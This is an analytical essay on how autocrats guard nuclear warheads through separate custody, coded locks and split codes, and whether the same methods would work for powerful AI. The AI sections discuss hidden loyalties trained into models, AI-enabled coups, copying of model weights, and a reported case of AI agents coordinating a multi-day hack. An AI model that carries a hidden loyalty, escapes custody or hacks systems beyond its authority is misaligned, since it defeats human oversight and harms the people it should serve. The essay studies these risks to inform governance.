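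The warheads may instead be held by the people who make them, who work under the ruling party department that supervises the arms industry. When state media showed Kim inspecting warheads in March 2023, he was with officials of the country's Nuclear Weapons Institute. American officials have suspected that warheads are also assembled and stored at Yongdok-tong, a site in the north-west where technicians test explosives for them. Beyond Parallel's *Yongdok-tong Nuclear High Explosive Test Facility* describes the site as critical to developing the warheads and notes reports of storage elsewhere. Custody by the makers would resemble the Soviet system before 1958, when the atomic industry kept the bombs. But soldiers could be in charge of a store beside a laboratory, so a building's location does not show who guards it.

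Kim's guard commands are the third candidate, though there is no good public evidence that they have any warheads. The argument for them is that they exist to protect Kim, which makes them the obvious choice for a ruler who fears his army, and that Saddam gave chemical shells to a similar service. This argument assumes that Kim thinks as the theory of coup-proofing predicts. Kim also has reasons to fear the guards, who are already closer to him than any missile officer.

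Slightly more evidence supports the possibility that the weapons makers hold the warheads and would hand them to missile units in a crisis than supports the other possible arrangements, but not enough for confidence. Custody may also differ between long-range missiles and the new short-range launchers. A photograph or defector's account of a handover, showing which organization delivered the warhead and who signed for its release, would be more informative about custody than another constitutional amendment.

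## Codes and locks in place of rival institutions

Kim Jong Un would have less need of a trusted custodian if he could leave warheads with his missile crews and keep the code that makes them work. A coded lock separates possession of a warhead from the ability to use it, without a second organisation to hold the warhead. Soldiers can keep the warhead beside the missile, which saves the time needed to bring it from a depot, while the ruler controls its use from the capital. He still has to trust the people who make the locks, keep the codes and send them out.

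### From combination locks to coded switches

A permissive action link, or coded warhead lock, can block launching as well as arming, according to the US Department of Defense's handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety*. Earlier locks were cruder. In the 1950s, some American pilots armed their bombs after take-off by entering six digits on a keypad, and their commanders could withhold the code until the aircraft was in the air, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a security engineering textbook chapter. Stevens (2001), an engineer who worked on weapon safety at Sandia, dates permissive action links to 1960–62 in his history *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*.

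In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, reported on the locks that engineers could quickly fit to American weapons in Europe. The Atomic Energy Commission recommended an electro-mechanical lock, which needed a preset number, for bombs and for the warheads of longer-range missiles. Some bombs could not easily take it, so they would get a mechanical combination lock as a stopgap. Wiesner also wanted an electronic lock inside the circuits of every future weapon. On 6 June, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered locks for all the weapons in NATO commands. Wiesner had estimated that this option, the widest of five, would cost about $23 million and be finished by August 1964.

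A lock stops any number of plotters who lack the code, whereas the two-person rule fails if both people join the plot. Locks also differ from the sensors that Stevens dates to 1958, which keep a weapon from arming until it has gone through something like a normal flight. The sensors in a missile warhead may register acceleration. They need no code, so they do not stop a mutinous launch. They matter more against a custodian who has a warhead but no missile, such as a secret police chief, because they make it harder for him to set off the warhead where it is.

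American designers eventually required that a weapon detonate only if the president had authorised its use, the weapon had sensed the right surroundings, and the officer in charge had given an unmistakable command.

### Who holds the code

Wiesner listed four possible aims for the locks, each technically harder than the one before:

1. To stop a single deranged person.
2. To meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
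3. To stop American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle.
4. To make the weapons useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized them.

He thought the available locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. They could not make a seized weapon completely useless, and he recommended more research on that.

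Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, describes allies as the original reason for the locks, though he also lists enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops as threats. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to install locks. The textbook chapter presents his order as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, but he signed it four months before the crisis began.

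Fitting a lock does not by itself centralise control. Wiesner pointed out that an officer at any level could hold the code, and that giving it to the American custodian beside the weapon would leave readiness and control unchanged. A ruler who fears a coup would therefore want the codes held outside the delivery force's chain of command. In the United States, the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, issues new launch codes. In an autocracy, the equivalent body might well belong to a security service, so the secret police could hold the codes needed to use the warheads without having the warheads themselves. The ruler must also trust whoever makes the locks, and proposals for locks on AI chips have the same problem.

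Soldiers may resent a lock that could stop them from carrying out an order, and if they set the code, they can make the lock useless. Bruce Blair claimed that the American launch code was once 00000000. In *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) objects that Blair confused permissive action links with other launch controls. Even if Bellovin is right about the device, the story would still show the risk of letting a weapon's users manage its codes.

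Codes protect a leader only until he sends them. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) argues that an American president who ordered a limited strike might release extra codes in case communications failed. Central control over the crews would then be weaker until new codes arrived, which takes about a day at a missile base and perhaps weeks for a submarine at sea. Separate custody has the same weakness, because warheads also leave the depot in a crisis.

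### Dividing a code among institutions

A warhead can be in only one depot, but a ruler can divide a code among several institutions so that some of them, acting together, can recover it. The mathematicians Blakley and Shamir independently worked out how in 1979. The textbook chapter links the idea to American fears that a Soviet strike on the leadership would leave the arsenal intact but useless. A backup system would let certain combinations of officials or commanders jointly arm the weapons in a crisis.

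The simplest version uses a straight line. Suppose the secret code is 7. The designer picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each institution one point on it: (1, 10) to the army, (2, 13) to the secret police and (3, 16) to the party. Many lines pass through any single point, so one institution cannot work out where the line crosses the axis. Any two institutions can work it out together, because two points determine a line. Practical schemes use a kind of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the code.

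Suppose, using the invented numbers from the earlier calculation, that each holder has a 2% chance of failing to act on a valid order and a 10% chance of joining a plot. A code that needs any two of three holders then fails when wanted only about 0.12% of the time, and plotters can misuse it 2.8% of the time, compared with 2% and 10% for a single custodian. If there is also a 5% chance that plotters win over all three holders together, the risk of misuse rises to about 7.7%, most of it from joint recruitment.

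An autocrat might still reject the scheme, because any two of the institutions could arm the weapons without him. That would be useful if an enemy had killed him but dangerous if the army and the secret police agreed to replace him. He could require his own share as well, but then killing him would disable the arsenal.

### Russian codes and the first strike

A code system can also protect soldiers from their ruler. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a book that Podvig edited, describes how Soviet and Russian launch orders work. Along with the order, the General Staff's central command post sends the crews the codes that release their missiles, a code that proves the order is genuine, and another that tells them which plan to follow. A crew that decided to fire on its own would have armed missiles but no release codes.

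The president apparently cannot start a nuclear war by himself either. The system sends out release codes only after a "missile attack" signal. For a first strike, officers would have to generate that signal by hand, on the orders of both the president and the defence minister. According to the chapter, this lets military leaders prevent the president from deciding on a first strike alone. In the United States, the president has sole authority to order nuclear use, and the codes he reads out only confirm his identity.

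The Russian procedure gives the defence minister a veto over the president, which a ruler mainly worried about his generals would hardly want. The veto looks more like a precaution against a mistaken or reckless order from the president. A security service that guarded warheads for the ruler would be unlikely to provide this protection, since its purpose would be to obey him.

The same procedures give the generals considerable power if the president disappears. The central command post, or a reserve one, has its own release codes, which it can use if it has lost contact with the president, instruments have recorded nuclear explosions on Russian territory, and the president gave permission beforehand. These conditions would make it hard for plotters to launch an unprovoked strike, but they rely on the people who operate the equipment. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff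 both supported the coup of August 1991.

Bruno Tertrais gives a less reassuring account in his introduction to Sokolski and Tertrais, where he writes that most informed sources believe any one of the three console-holders can launch a strike. If they are right, the minister has no veto, and the president cannot veto a launch by the minister. The accounts may differ because one describes the official procedure and the other describes what is technically possible. There is almost no public information about the system, according to the chapter's notes, which rely mainly on a book Blair published in 1995, so the details may also be out of date.

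### Guards and codes in Ukraine, 1991–92

The collapse of the Soviet Union tested both guards and codes, because Ukraine became independent with Soviet missiles, bombers and warheads on its territory. In the autumn of 1991 Ukraine's new military staff studied whether the country could take control of these weapons and use them to deter Russia. Nikolai Sokov reports in his chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais that the study found control possible in principle. Experts in Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces agreed, estimating that Ukraine could gain operational control in nine months. A research institute in Kharkiv that developed missile guidance systems reportedly worked on the problem, probably until the end of 1992.

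By the end of April 1992, officers in all the strategic units in Ukraine had sworn allegiance to the new state. The warhead keepers, who belonged to Moscow's 12th Main Directorate, were slower to do so. Staff at two storage sites on air bases took the oath in May, which gave Ukraine physical control of some nuclear weapons, and the rest followed by 1993. Separate custody delayed the transfer but did not prevent it. The guards lived in Ukraine and had to choose between two governments, while the codes stayed in Moscow. Sokov writes that Ukraine needed only the arming codes to have full control of the weapons, though there were persistent rumours that Ukrainians were working on them.

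Russian officers who wanted the warheads back had some reason to exaggerate the danger, so the nine-month estimate may be too short. A mutinous brigade would also lack Ukraine's missile industry. In any case, a lock need not last nine months to defeat a coup, because most coups are over in days. Locks are much better suited to stopping coups than to protecting warheads after a country breaks up, when the new owner can keep trying.

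The codes did not stop Ukraine and Belarus from bargaining with the warheads. In February 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk halted the return of short-range weapons to Russia, officially because Ukraine could not monitor their destruction. In April the defence minister of Belarus demanded compensation and security guarantees for giving up the weapons there. Ukrainians also discussed installing equipment to block Moscow's launch orders to missiles in Ukraine. A government can block a launch without being able to fire the missiles itself, just as a custodian can refuse to release a warhead he cannot use.

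Without the codes, Ukraine could not quickly take control of the weapons while the governments negotiated, but it gave them up for other reasons. Its missiles could not hit anything nearer than the Urals, so they could not threaten Moscow, and it would have had to build an expensive industry to maintain and replace the warheads. The United States also firmly opposed new nuclear states. The last withdrawals from the former Soviet republics ended in 1996.

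### Should nuclear states share their locks?

The United States refused to help China with coded locks in the 1990s. In 1999 Todd Sechser wrote in the Carnegie Endowment article on Pakistan's coup that Washington should consider declassifying its early lock designs for India and Pakistan. Until then it had shared them only with its closest European allies, for fear of undermining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sechser argued that the treaty bans help with making weapons but does not expressly ban help with safeguarding existing ones. He added that an accidental nuclear war would harm non-proliferation more than modest assistance would.

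Cost was another obstacle. Sechser quotes an Indian writer, Kapil Kak, who thought India could "ill afford" command systems as elaborate as those in the West. Simple locks would have been cheaper, but they could tempt a government to put warheads on its missiles in peacetime. Pakistan and India would then have had less warning time in a crisis, and less protection if the locks proved unreliable.

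Sechser also hoped that American help could have strengthened civilian control in Pakistan, but the army controlled the arsenal and could have kept the codes from the prime minister. The army probably holds the codes to whatever locks Pakistan has now.

### Did locks end separate custody?

There is little evidence that better locks led any state to give up separate custody. In the United States, civilians gave up custody of the weapons at dispersed military sites in 1959, before permissive action links existed. The locks may have made the final transfer in 1966–67 easier, but they were not among the main reasons for it.

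Where Washington distrusted the user, it kept both locks and custody. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) provides for coded locks as well as American custody of weapons meant for allied forces. It also lists removing critical parts of a weapon and storing them securely elsewhere as a form of use control. China probably acquired locks too, and has still kept warheads apart from its missiles.

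The Soviet silo missiles are the closest case of codes replacing separate custody, since they got permanent warheads just as engineers began to design the command system that sends out the release codes. But Moscow wanted armed missiles for retaliation anyway. Britain's missile submarines carry complete weapons without coded locks, so the need for readiness can end separate custody even where there are no locks. India could be a clearer case if it keeps warheads on its canister missiles in peacetime and relies on codes to keep them under civilian control.

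## Does the warhead comparison fit powerful AI?

If autocrats keep warheads from soldiers because they fear coups, they might do something similar with powerful AI. A ruler who worried about what his generals could do with an AI system might give one agency custody of it and let another operate it. That would make sense only if AI could help plotters and the custodian could keep it from them.

Writers often compare AI with nuclear weapons, but they seldom consider warhead custody as protection against coups. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorted them into four areas: the early control of a new technology, strategy between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of these areas concerns rival bodies inside one state. The closest work she cites is by Jeffrey Ding,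 who studied when countries share nuclear safety technology and considered "Permissive Action Links for AI", which would be locks rather than custodians. Her search covered only works in English and ended in 2025, so it may have missed a closer match.

Hatz argues that comparing nuclear weapons with AI can be useful even where they differ, because it helps to know when a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. The custody comparison may be useful mainly in this way.

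### How AI could help a plotter

Coups often fail because people refuse to take part, as key army units did in Moscow in August 1991. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the argument to dictators, who now need other people to run the state but might not if AI that follows their commands could do it.

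Davidson and his co-authors also warn about hidden loyalties. Someone who controls a model's training could make it behave normally in tests but favour him when it matters. If an army then installed the model in its drones and planning systems, that outsider could control part of its force even if no officer had joined the plot. A model that helped to train its successor might pass the loyalty on. Researchers have trained test models to change their behaviour when a trigger appears, so the basic technique exists. Making a model recognise a coup and support the right side would be much harder.

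Their other concern is that a few people could have exclusive access to the best systems and use thousands or millions of copies to plan, write propaganda and break into computer networks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an extreme case, "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system could subvert any political or military authority. That conclusion depends on a system far beyond human ability, an idea that AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls "ambiguous and unproven".

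Even without superintelligence, AI looks more useful to plotters than a warhead in a distant depot. An AI system might help them break into the telephone network, work out which commanders are wavering, and send each one a convincing message that the others have already changed sides.

A plotter with powerful AI still needs soldiers as long as people carry the rifles and drive the tanks, because software cannot hold a palace. The danger therefore depends on how far a state has automated its forces, and a ruler can choose not to automate them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand consequential decisions to anyone or anything else. But a ruler could make every decision himself and still want machines that carry out his orders without question.

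The ruler can use AI too, to search his officers' messages for signs of a plot. This may not be enough if AI also reduces the number of people a plot needs. Quinlivan's point that skilled officers must recruit more plotters, and so risk exposure, is weaker if machines can replace the recruits.

A plotter would also have to trust the system. If it makes mistakes, or its maker has given it a hidden loyalty, he may be arrested or find that he has seized power for someone else. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) raises a related problem for rulers, who cannot threaten an AI agent or force it to confess. It predicts that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term, because AI agents could break the law and undermine the regime. That prediction assumes developers will fail to control AI, whereas Davidson and his co-authors worry mostly about AI that obeys the wrong person.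 A ruler has reason to fear both, but they require different precautions.

### A warhead in a depot and a model on a server

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The weights are therefore the closest equivalent to a warhead, and the computers to a missile, but the likeness is limited.

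| Feature | Warhead | AI model | Effect on separate custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Needs scarce material and a factory | Needs access to the weights and somewhere to store them | A thief can take the model and leave the original in place |
| Everyday use | Stays in storage | Runs daily for many offices | A ruler who locks it away loses its benefits |
| Age | An old one still deters | Loses value as better models appear | The guards' work has to start again with each new model |
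| Equipment | Needs a missile or aircraft | Needs chips and electricity | A ruler can also guard the equipment |
| Independent action | None | Can carry out tasks and sometimes get round controls | The custodian has to contain the model as well as keep thieves out |

The most serious difference is that a model's weights can be copied. A colonel who steals a warhead has only that one, and the depot's staff can discover the theft by counting what is left. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that weight files can be terabytes in size, yet someone with unthrottled access could copy them easily. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to cross a connection of ten gigabits per second. If the custodian limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same copy would take about three months. Guards would still be worth having, but they would have to watch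 cables and storage drives as closely as doors, and they might never learn that a copy had been taken.

The chips are easier to guard because they are physical objects. A plotter who stole a large model's weights but had only a few machines could run only a few copies, not the vast workforce that Davidson and his co-authors describe. Hatz reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips for this reason, accept that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could weaken such controls.

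Everyday use seems at first to rule out separate custody of AI models. Rulers can keep warheads in a mountain because nobody needs them on an ordinary day, but a model is useful only while it is running. Censors, intelligence analysts and army planners might all want to use it every day. Separate custody of warheads weakened wherever the weapons had to be ready at all times, as on Soviet silo missiles and British submarines.

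However, people can use a model without having its weights. They can send a question to a distant computer and get an answer, which is how commercial AI companies sell access to their models. A depot guard eventually has to give the missile brigade its warhead, and from then on he has no control over it. The body that runs a model could serve the army for years without handing over the weights, and could cut off access at any moment. In this respect, separate custody suits AI better than it suits warheads.

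A custodian of powerful AI would be both more useful and more powerful than a custodian of warheads. A depot commander knows only that someone has asked for warheads, while whoever runs the model could read every question the generals ask and quietly change the answers. If every ministry relied on the same service, a quarrel, a fault or an enemy attack could also cut them all off at once.

An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, so a drone that depends on a model in the capital may be useless in battle. The army would want copies on its own equipment, and the ruler would face a choice like the one nuclear states face over putting armed missiles on alert. He could give soldiers smaller models and keep the best one in the capital, much as he might release short-range warheads and hold back the rest. But this might not protect him from a coup, because an army might need only modest models to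 run its drones, and drones near the capital could be more useful in a coup than the best model.

Unlike a warhead, an AI model can also act on its own and could try to escape custody. METR, an institute that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026 agents belonging to the American company OpenAI coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A custodian could therefore keep every disloyal officer away from an AI system and still not be sure of controlling it.

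A model's ability to act could benefit a ruler. A permissive action link checks a code, but it cannot check whether an order is legal or whether the person giving it is taking part in a coup. A developer could try to train a model not to assist a coup. An autocrat would want the model to refuse everyone's unlawful orders except his own, and he would have to trust the developer to train it that way. Rulers must also trust the makers of coded locks, but the problem is worse with AI because engineers can take a lock apart and understand it, and nobody can yet inspect a model's weights as reliably.

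### A few months' advantage

Separate custody of warheads works because a plotter who cannot open the depot cannot get a warhead elsewhere, but he can often get a powerful AI model elsewhere. Many developers publish "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, an American research institute, found in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was about 8 points on the institute's capability index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Even if a ruler guarded the world's best model perfectly, his generals could probably download an equally capable one within half a year.

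The gap is wider in cyber capabilities, which may matter most to a plotter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in this field. The most capable of them was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

These estimates may be too low. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, says the gap on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It warns that the index is incomplete because it tests models in simple, standardised setups, without the software that developers train them to use. If closed models gain more from that software, their real lead is longer. A lead of months is still much shorter than the years a government needs to build a first warhead.

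A short lead may still be worth something, according to AI Frontiers' commentary on non-proliferation. Even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon gives a state most of the strategic advantage of having one, whereas the value of AI depends on how well it performs compared with what others have. A plotter with last spring's model would face a ruler with this autumn's. That helps the ruler if the two are competing directly, as when one is trying to break into a network that the other is defending, but much less if the plotter needs only a certain level of ability, such as enough to write persuasive messages to a few hundred officers.

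The lead would also matter more if progress became much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a country or company at the frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance. A lead of a few months might then be decisive, and guarding the newest model would be very important.

A general who downloads an AI model's weights does not gain control of the systems that the state has connected to its drones, cameras and payrolls. Those connections are specific to one government, and no company publishes them. An autocrat who wanted to keep AI out of a plotter's hands would therefore gain more from guarding access to the working systems than from guarding the weights. This weakens the comparison with warheads, because the problem is more like protecting a telephone exchange, and the KGB's control of Gorbachev's telephones was more dangerous to him than anyone's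 control of a warhead.

### What China and Russia do now

China controls its AI companies closely, but there is no public sign that a separate body holds their models. The Cyberspace Administration of China is both a state agency and the office of a Communist Party commission. Since 2023 it has required companies to register many public AI services and pass a security assessment, mainly to control the content these services give the public. A 2017 law also requires companies to support the work of the intelligence services, and many private firms have party committees. The state can probably get a company's weights by demanding them, even if it does not hold them itself.

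The Chinese government has also tried to control the people who know how to build the models. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets or be detained by the Americans. These limits resemble the secrecy around the first Soviet bombs. They are aimed at foreign governments and would do little to hinder an officer plotting a coup in Beijing.

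The Chinese army uses publicly available models. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces had adapted an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for military intelligence work. In 2025 it reported that army tenders had begun to mention DeepSeek's models. A unit that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has both the model and the means to use it, so no custodian can withhold it. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models, and by allowing this the government has made them available to its own officers too.

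If the party later became worried, it would probably treat military AI as it treats warheads, by relying on its own commissars and investigators instead of giving the models to a rival service.

Russia's best-known AI models come from the state-controlled bank Sberbank and from Yandex, an internet company whose Russian business was sold to Russian investors in 2024. The defence ministry set up its own AI department in 2022. The security services can put pressure on both companies, but there is no good public evidence that the FSB stores their models or decides which parts of the army may use them. Either country could have a secret arrangement, but it would be less likely to achieve much because both armies rely on commercial and open-weight models.

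### Giving AI to one trusted body

The warhead cases also suggest a rival prediction, that autocrats will entrust their most powerful AI to a single loyal organisation, as Iran did with its long-range missiles. Rulers have a strong reason to do this because AI weights can be copied. Each additional body that holds the weights is another place where a spy could steal them, whereas splitting custody of warheads does not create more warheads.

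The risk of foreign theft also gives governments a reason to take custody of powerful AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the American research institute RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. It also notes that a commission advising the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024. An autocrat who fears American spies has the same incentive and fewer legal obstacles.

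Leaving AI with companies could also worry an autocrat. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies may develop intelligence analysis and cyberweapons that rival those of states, and that governments may come to depend on them. A company's founder could then gain political power without intending to. An autocrat who saw this happening might take over the company or put someone he trusts in charge. He would be unlikely to give a second company the same power as a check on the first.

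Concentrating control of powerful AI in one organisation would make its head very dangerous. The Soviet leaders who had Beria arrested in 1953 succeeded because his own men could not protect him in time. The head of an AI agency whose systems ran the state's surveillance might discover a similar plot in advance.

Neither prediction fits China or Russia so far, since companies hold most of the leading models in both. For now, concentration seems more likely to come next, because rulers worry more about falling behind foreign rivals than about what their own officials might do with AI. A scare at home could change that, much as Iraq multiplied its security agencies only after its security chief nearly carried out a coup in 1973.

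## Dividing AI models, computing power and operating authority among rival agencies

A ruler who did not want to depend on one AI agency could divide its work among several, as India long divided its warheads among atomic scientists, defence researchers and the armed forces. No government has announced such a scheme for AI, but engineers are developing tools that could support one, mostly to protect American companies' models from foreign spies.

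### What a ruler could divide

| Part | Who might hold it | What the holder could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A security service | Withhold them, or run the model secretly if it also has the key and some computers |
| Computing power | A ministry | Switch the model off, run a different one, or copy the weights during use unless the chips prevent it |
| Right to train or change the model | A research institute or company | Hide a loyalty in the model or remove its safeguards |
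| Right to approve tasks | A party office | Refuse a proper request or approve an improper one |
| Logs of use | An auditor | Read what everyone asks, and hide or invent evidence |

The weights are the most valuable part to steal. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) found that a thief who has them needs only computing power and the model's design to run the model, and he might infer the design from the weights. Running a model also costs far less than training it.

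The host of a model can monitor its users and cut them off, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the host cannot do this to someone who has their own copy of the weights. Permits and logs therefore restrain only the people who use the official copy.

### Four agencies and one model

Suppose a security service stores the weights in encrypted form, a ministry runs the data centre, a party office issues permits to run the model, and the army uses it. The security service and the party office each have half of the key that decrypts the weights. The data centre logs every request and sends the log to the party office. The research institute that trained the model has no part in running it.

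For a routine request, such as help planning a month's fuel deliveries, army staff tell the party office which unit needs the model, for what and for how long. The office signs a permit for 500 chips for 30 days and sends those chips its half of the decryption key. The security service checks the signature, then sends the encrypted weights and the other half of the key. The chips decrypt the weights and run the model. Officers type questions and get answers but never receive the weights, and after 30 days the chips delete everything.

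The party office cannot easily judge such a request, because fuel for an exercise near the capital could also be fuel for a coup. Davidson and colleagues warn that some misuse looks identical to legal activity and becomes visible only over many sessions. They recommend reviewing logs afterwards as well as monitoring requests as they arrive. A weekly review might catch plotters who spend months preparing, but not a general who asks for his plan on Monday night and acts on Tuesday.

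Foreign hackers might get into the army's network at three in the morning, when the army wants the model to find them but the duty officer at the party office does not answer, perhaps because the hackers have cut his line. The ruler could give the army an emergency permit that works for six hours without anyone's approval. But a plotter would want the same permit, and the Moscow plotters of August 1991 began by declaring a state of emergency. The ruler could limit the permit to defending networks, but software would then have to distinguish defence from attack. Davidson and colleagues note that finding a weakness to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it.

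The four agencies form six pairs that could plot together. The party office and the army are the most dangerous pair because they don't have to break anything. The office issues a valid permit for a false purpose, and the security service and the ministry do their part because the paperwork is correct. The logs would not expose the plot because they go to the party office. The security service and the party office could also succeed, since together they have the weights and the whole key, and a secret police force probably has its own computers.

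Collusion between the ministry and any other agency is dangerous, because the decrypted weights are in the ministry's building during every approved run. The ministry could accept tasks from the army outside the permit and leave them out of the log, or copy the weights for the security service or the party office. The army and the security service would find collusion hardest, because they would lack the data centre and half of the key, although the army could send troops to the data centre while the model was running.

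The scheme therefore protects much better against one disloyal agency than against two. The security service could block a false permit if it judged the purpose of each request as well as checking the signature, but that would give it a veto over the army's daily work.

### Where the scheme fails, and how far technology can help

Encryption protects the weights in storage and on their way to the data centre, but the chips must decrypt them to calculate. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during calculation. The chip keeps data encrypted everywhere outside a protected area and sends a signed statement, called an attestation, of what software it is running. In the example, both holders would release their halves of the key only to chips running approved software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, but RAND judged it not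 ready for production in mid-2024.

The technology still had gaps two years later. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, that the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a separate processor. Vendors also don't claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks. That is a serious weakness in the four-agency scheme, because the ministry owns the building and its staff can open the cabinets. The draft also calls for physical limits on how fast data can leave the rooms that contain the weights. These would slow a thief, but only if someone other than the ministry installed and inspected them. The scheme would also need attestation to several parties at once, which was the topic of a talk at a July 2026 workshop, according to the agenda from NIST (2026), the American standards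 agency.

Multi-party approval is the most mature of the technical means and resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. RAND recommended it at the third of its five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Software can enforce it by splitting a key among the approvers. The draft standard requires two people to approve operations on the weights, at least one of them a specially vetted custodian. It quotes general NIST guidance that organisations should consider rotating the duty to reduce collusion, and should weigh the danger of delay in emergencies that need an immediate response.

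Requiring approval from two people fails if both in practice answer to the same superior. Few engineers know how to run the most advanced models, so the ministry and the security service might recruit from the same small group or borrow each other's staff when something broke. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the model weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If 30 people were divided among four agencies, each would have seven or eight, and most would probably know one another. Keeping the agencies independent requires separate staffs, which means giving more people access.

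Keys and permits do not protect against whoever trains the model. If the institute's director had secretly made the model loyal to himself, the four agencies could follow every rule and still be using a compromised model. Davidson and colleagues suggest dividing the training as well. One team would write the rules for the model's behaviour, another would turn them into training data, and a third would train the model. The teams would also store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places, so that anyone could detect later changes. Davidson and colleagues concede that two people could still conspire to write and approve the code for a hidden loyalty.

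Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, reopens the problem because technical staff do it often and it can remove a model's safeguards. An army would want a model fine-tuned on its own manuals and maps, so the ruler could not forbid all changes after the model is first fingerprinted. The ruler also cannot lock up what the trainers know. A later RAND report describes the techniques behind AI progress as spread across code, documents, messages and people, which makes them much harder to contain than weights. A few defectors from the institute might be able to build another model for anyone with enough chips.

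Limits built into the chips could give the trainers less power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training so that using the model outside approved environments requires a key from an oversight body. An institute that trained on such chips could not take away a working model. But locking does not stop misuse inside the approved environment, and the article presents it mainly as a way to delay or control deployment. Model locking remains a proposal. Thiergart and colleagues write that security features in chips take years to develop, so buyers must influence the design early.

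Researchers are also trying to divide the model itself, but the two methods described here are not ready for a government's most powerful model. One puts some of the model's layers on the user's machine and the rest on a server, so that neither has the whole model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that communication between the two parts causes delay, and that early work on large language models has not measured how the choice of where to split the model affects the risk of theft. The other method uses a small set of important weights as a key, so that a stolen copy without them is much less useful. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) tested this on models that classify images and text, but left large language models and sharing the key among several holders to future work.

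Security standards are also unfinished. In 2024 RAND considered its highest security level, protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, not yet possible. The task force behind the draft standard hopes to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) was still an initial public draft in July 2026. In August RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a design for buildings that would run trained models at the highest level, with separate compartments and one-way data links. RAND's 2024 report and the draft standard are written for an organisation protecting its own models, mainly from foreign states and its own employees. A ruler who divided a model among agencies that distrust each other would need the same tools to work without a trusted owner.

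### Independence and daily friction

Separate nuclear bodies can easily end up under one person, as they did under Husayn Kamil in Iraq and still are under Russia's defence minister. For AI agencies to be independent, the ruler would have to appoint their heads separately and give each agency its own staff, money and communications. The agencies would also need separate technical suppliers, because one company that maintained all their software could do more harm than any one of the four agencies.

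RAND's benchmarks specify two independent layers of security at the third security level, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth. One organisation can build several technical layers, but a ruler would have difficulty finding eight agencies that would not communicate with each other.

Rivalry would also be more disruptive for AI than for warheads, because people use a model every day. If three agencies had to act on each request, the invented 2% failure rate from the earlier calculation would cause about 6% of valid requests to fail, or about 59 a day out of 1,000. Standing permits for routine work would reduce the number of approvals, but a plotter could use any of those permits without seeking further approval.

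Obstruction would also be hard to prove. A ministry that dislikes the army can give it slow machines and blame cooling problems, whereas a depot commander who refuses to release a warhead does so openly. Army units that got poor service would have good reason to download an open-weight model instead. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that most reduce productivity and collaboration, even for a single company whose staff all want the same model to work.

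### A check on misuse or a tool for the ruler?

Soldiers and police can refuse an order, and divided custody of AI could replace that check if automated forces removed it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that soldiers and police can also stand aside while others overthrow the government. If several officials had to approve each use of a powerful model, one of them might still refuse to let it plan a massacre. The Russian defence minister apparently has a similar veto over a nuclear first strike.

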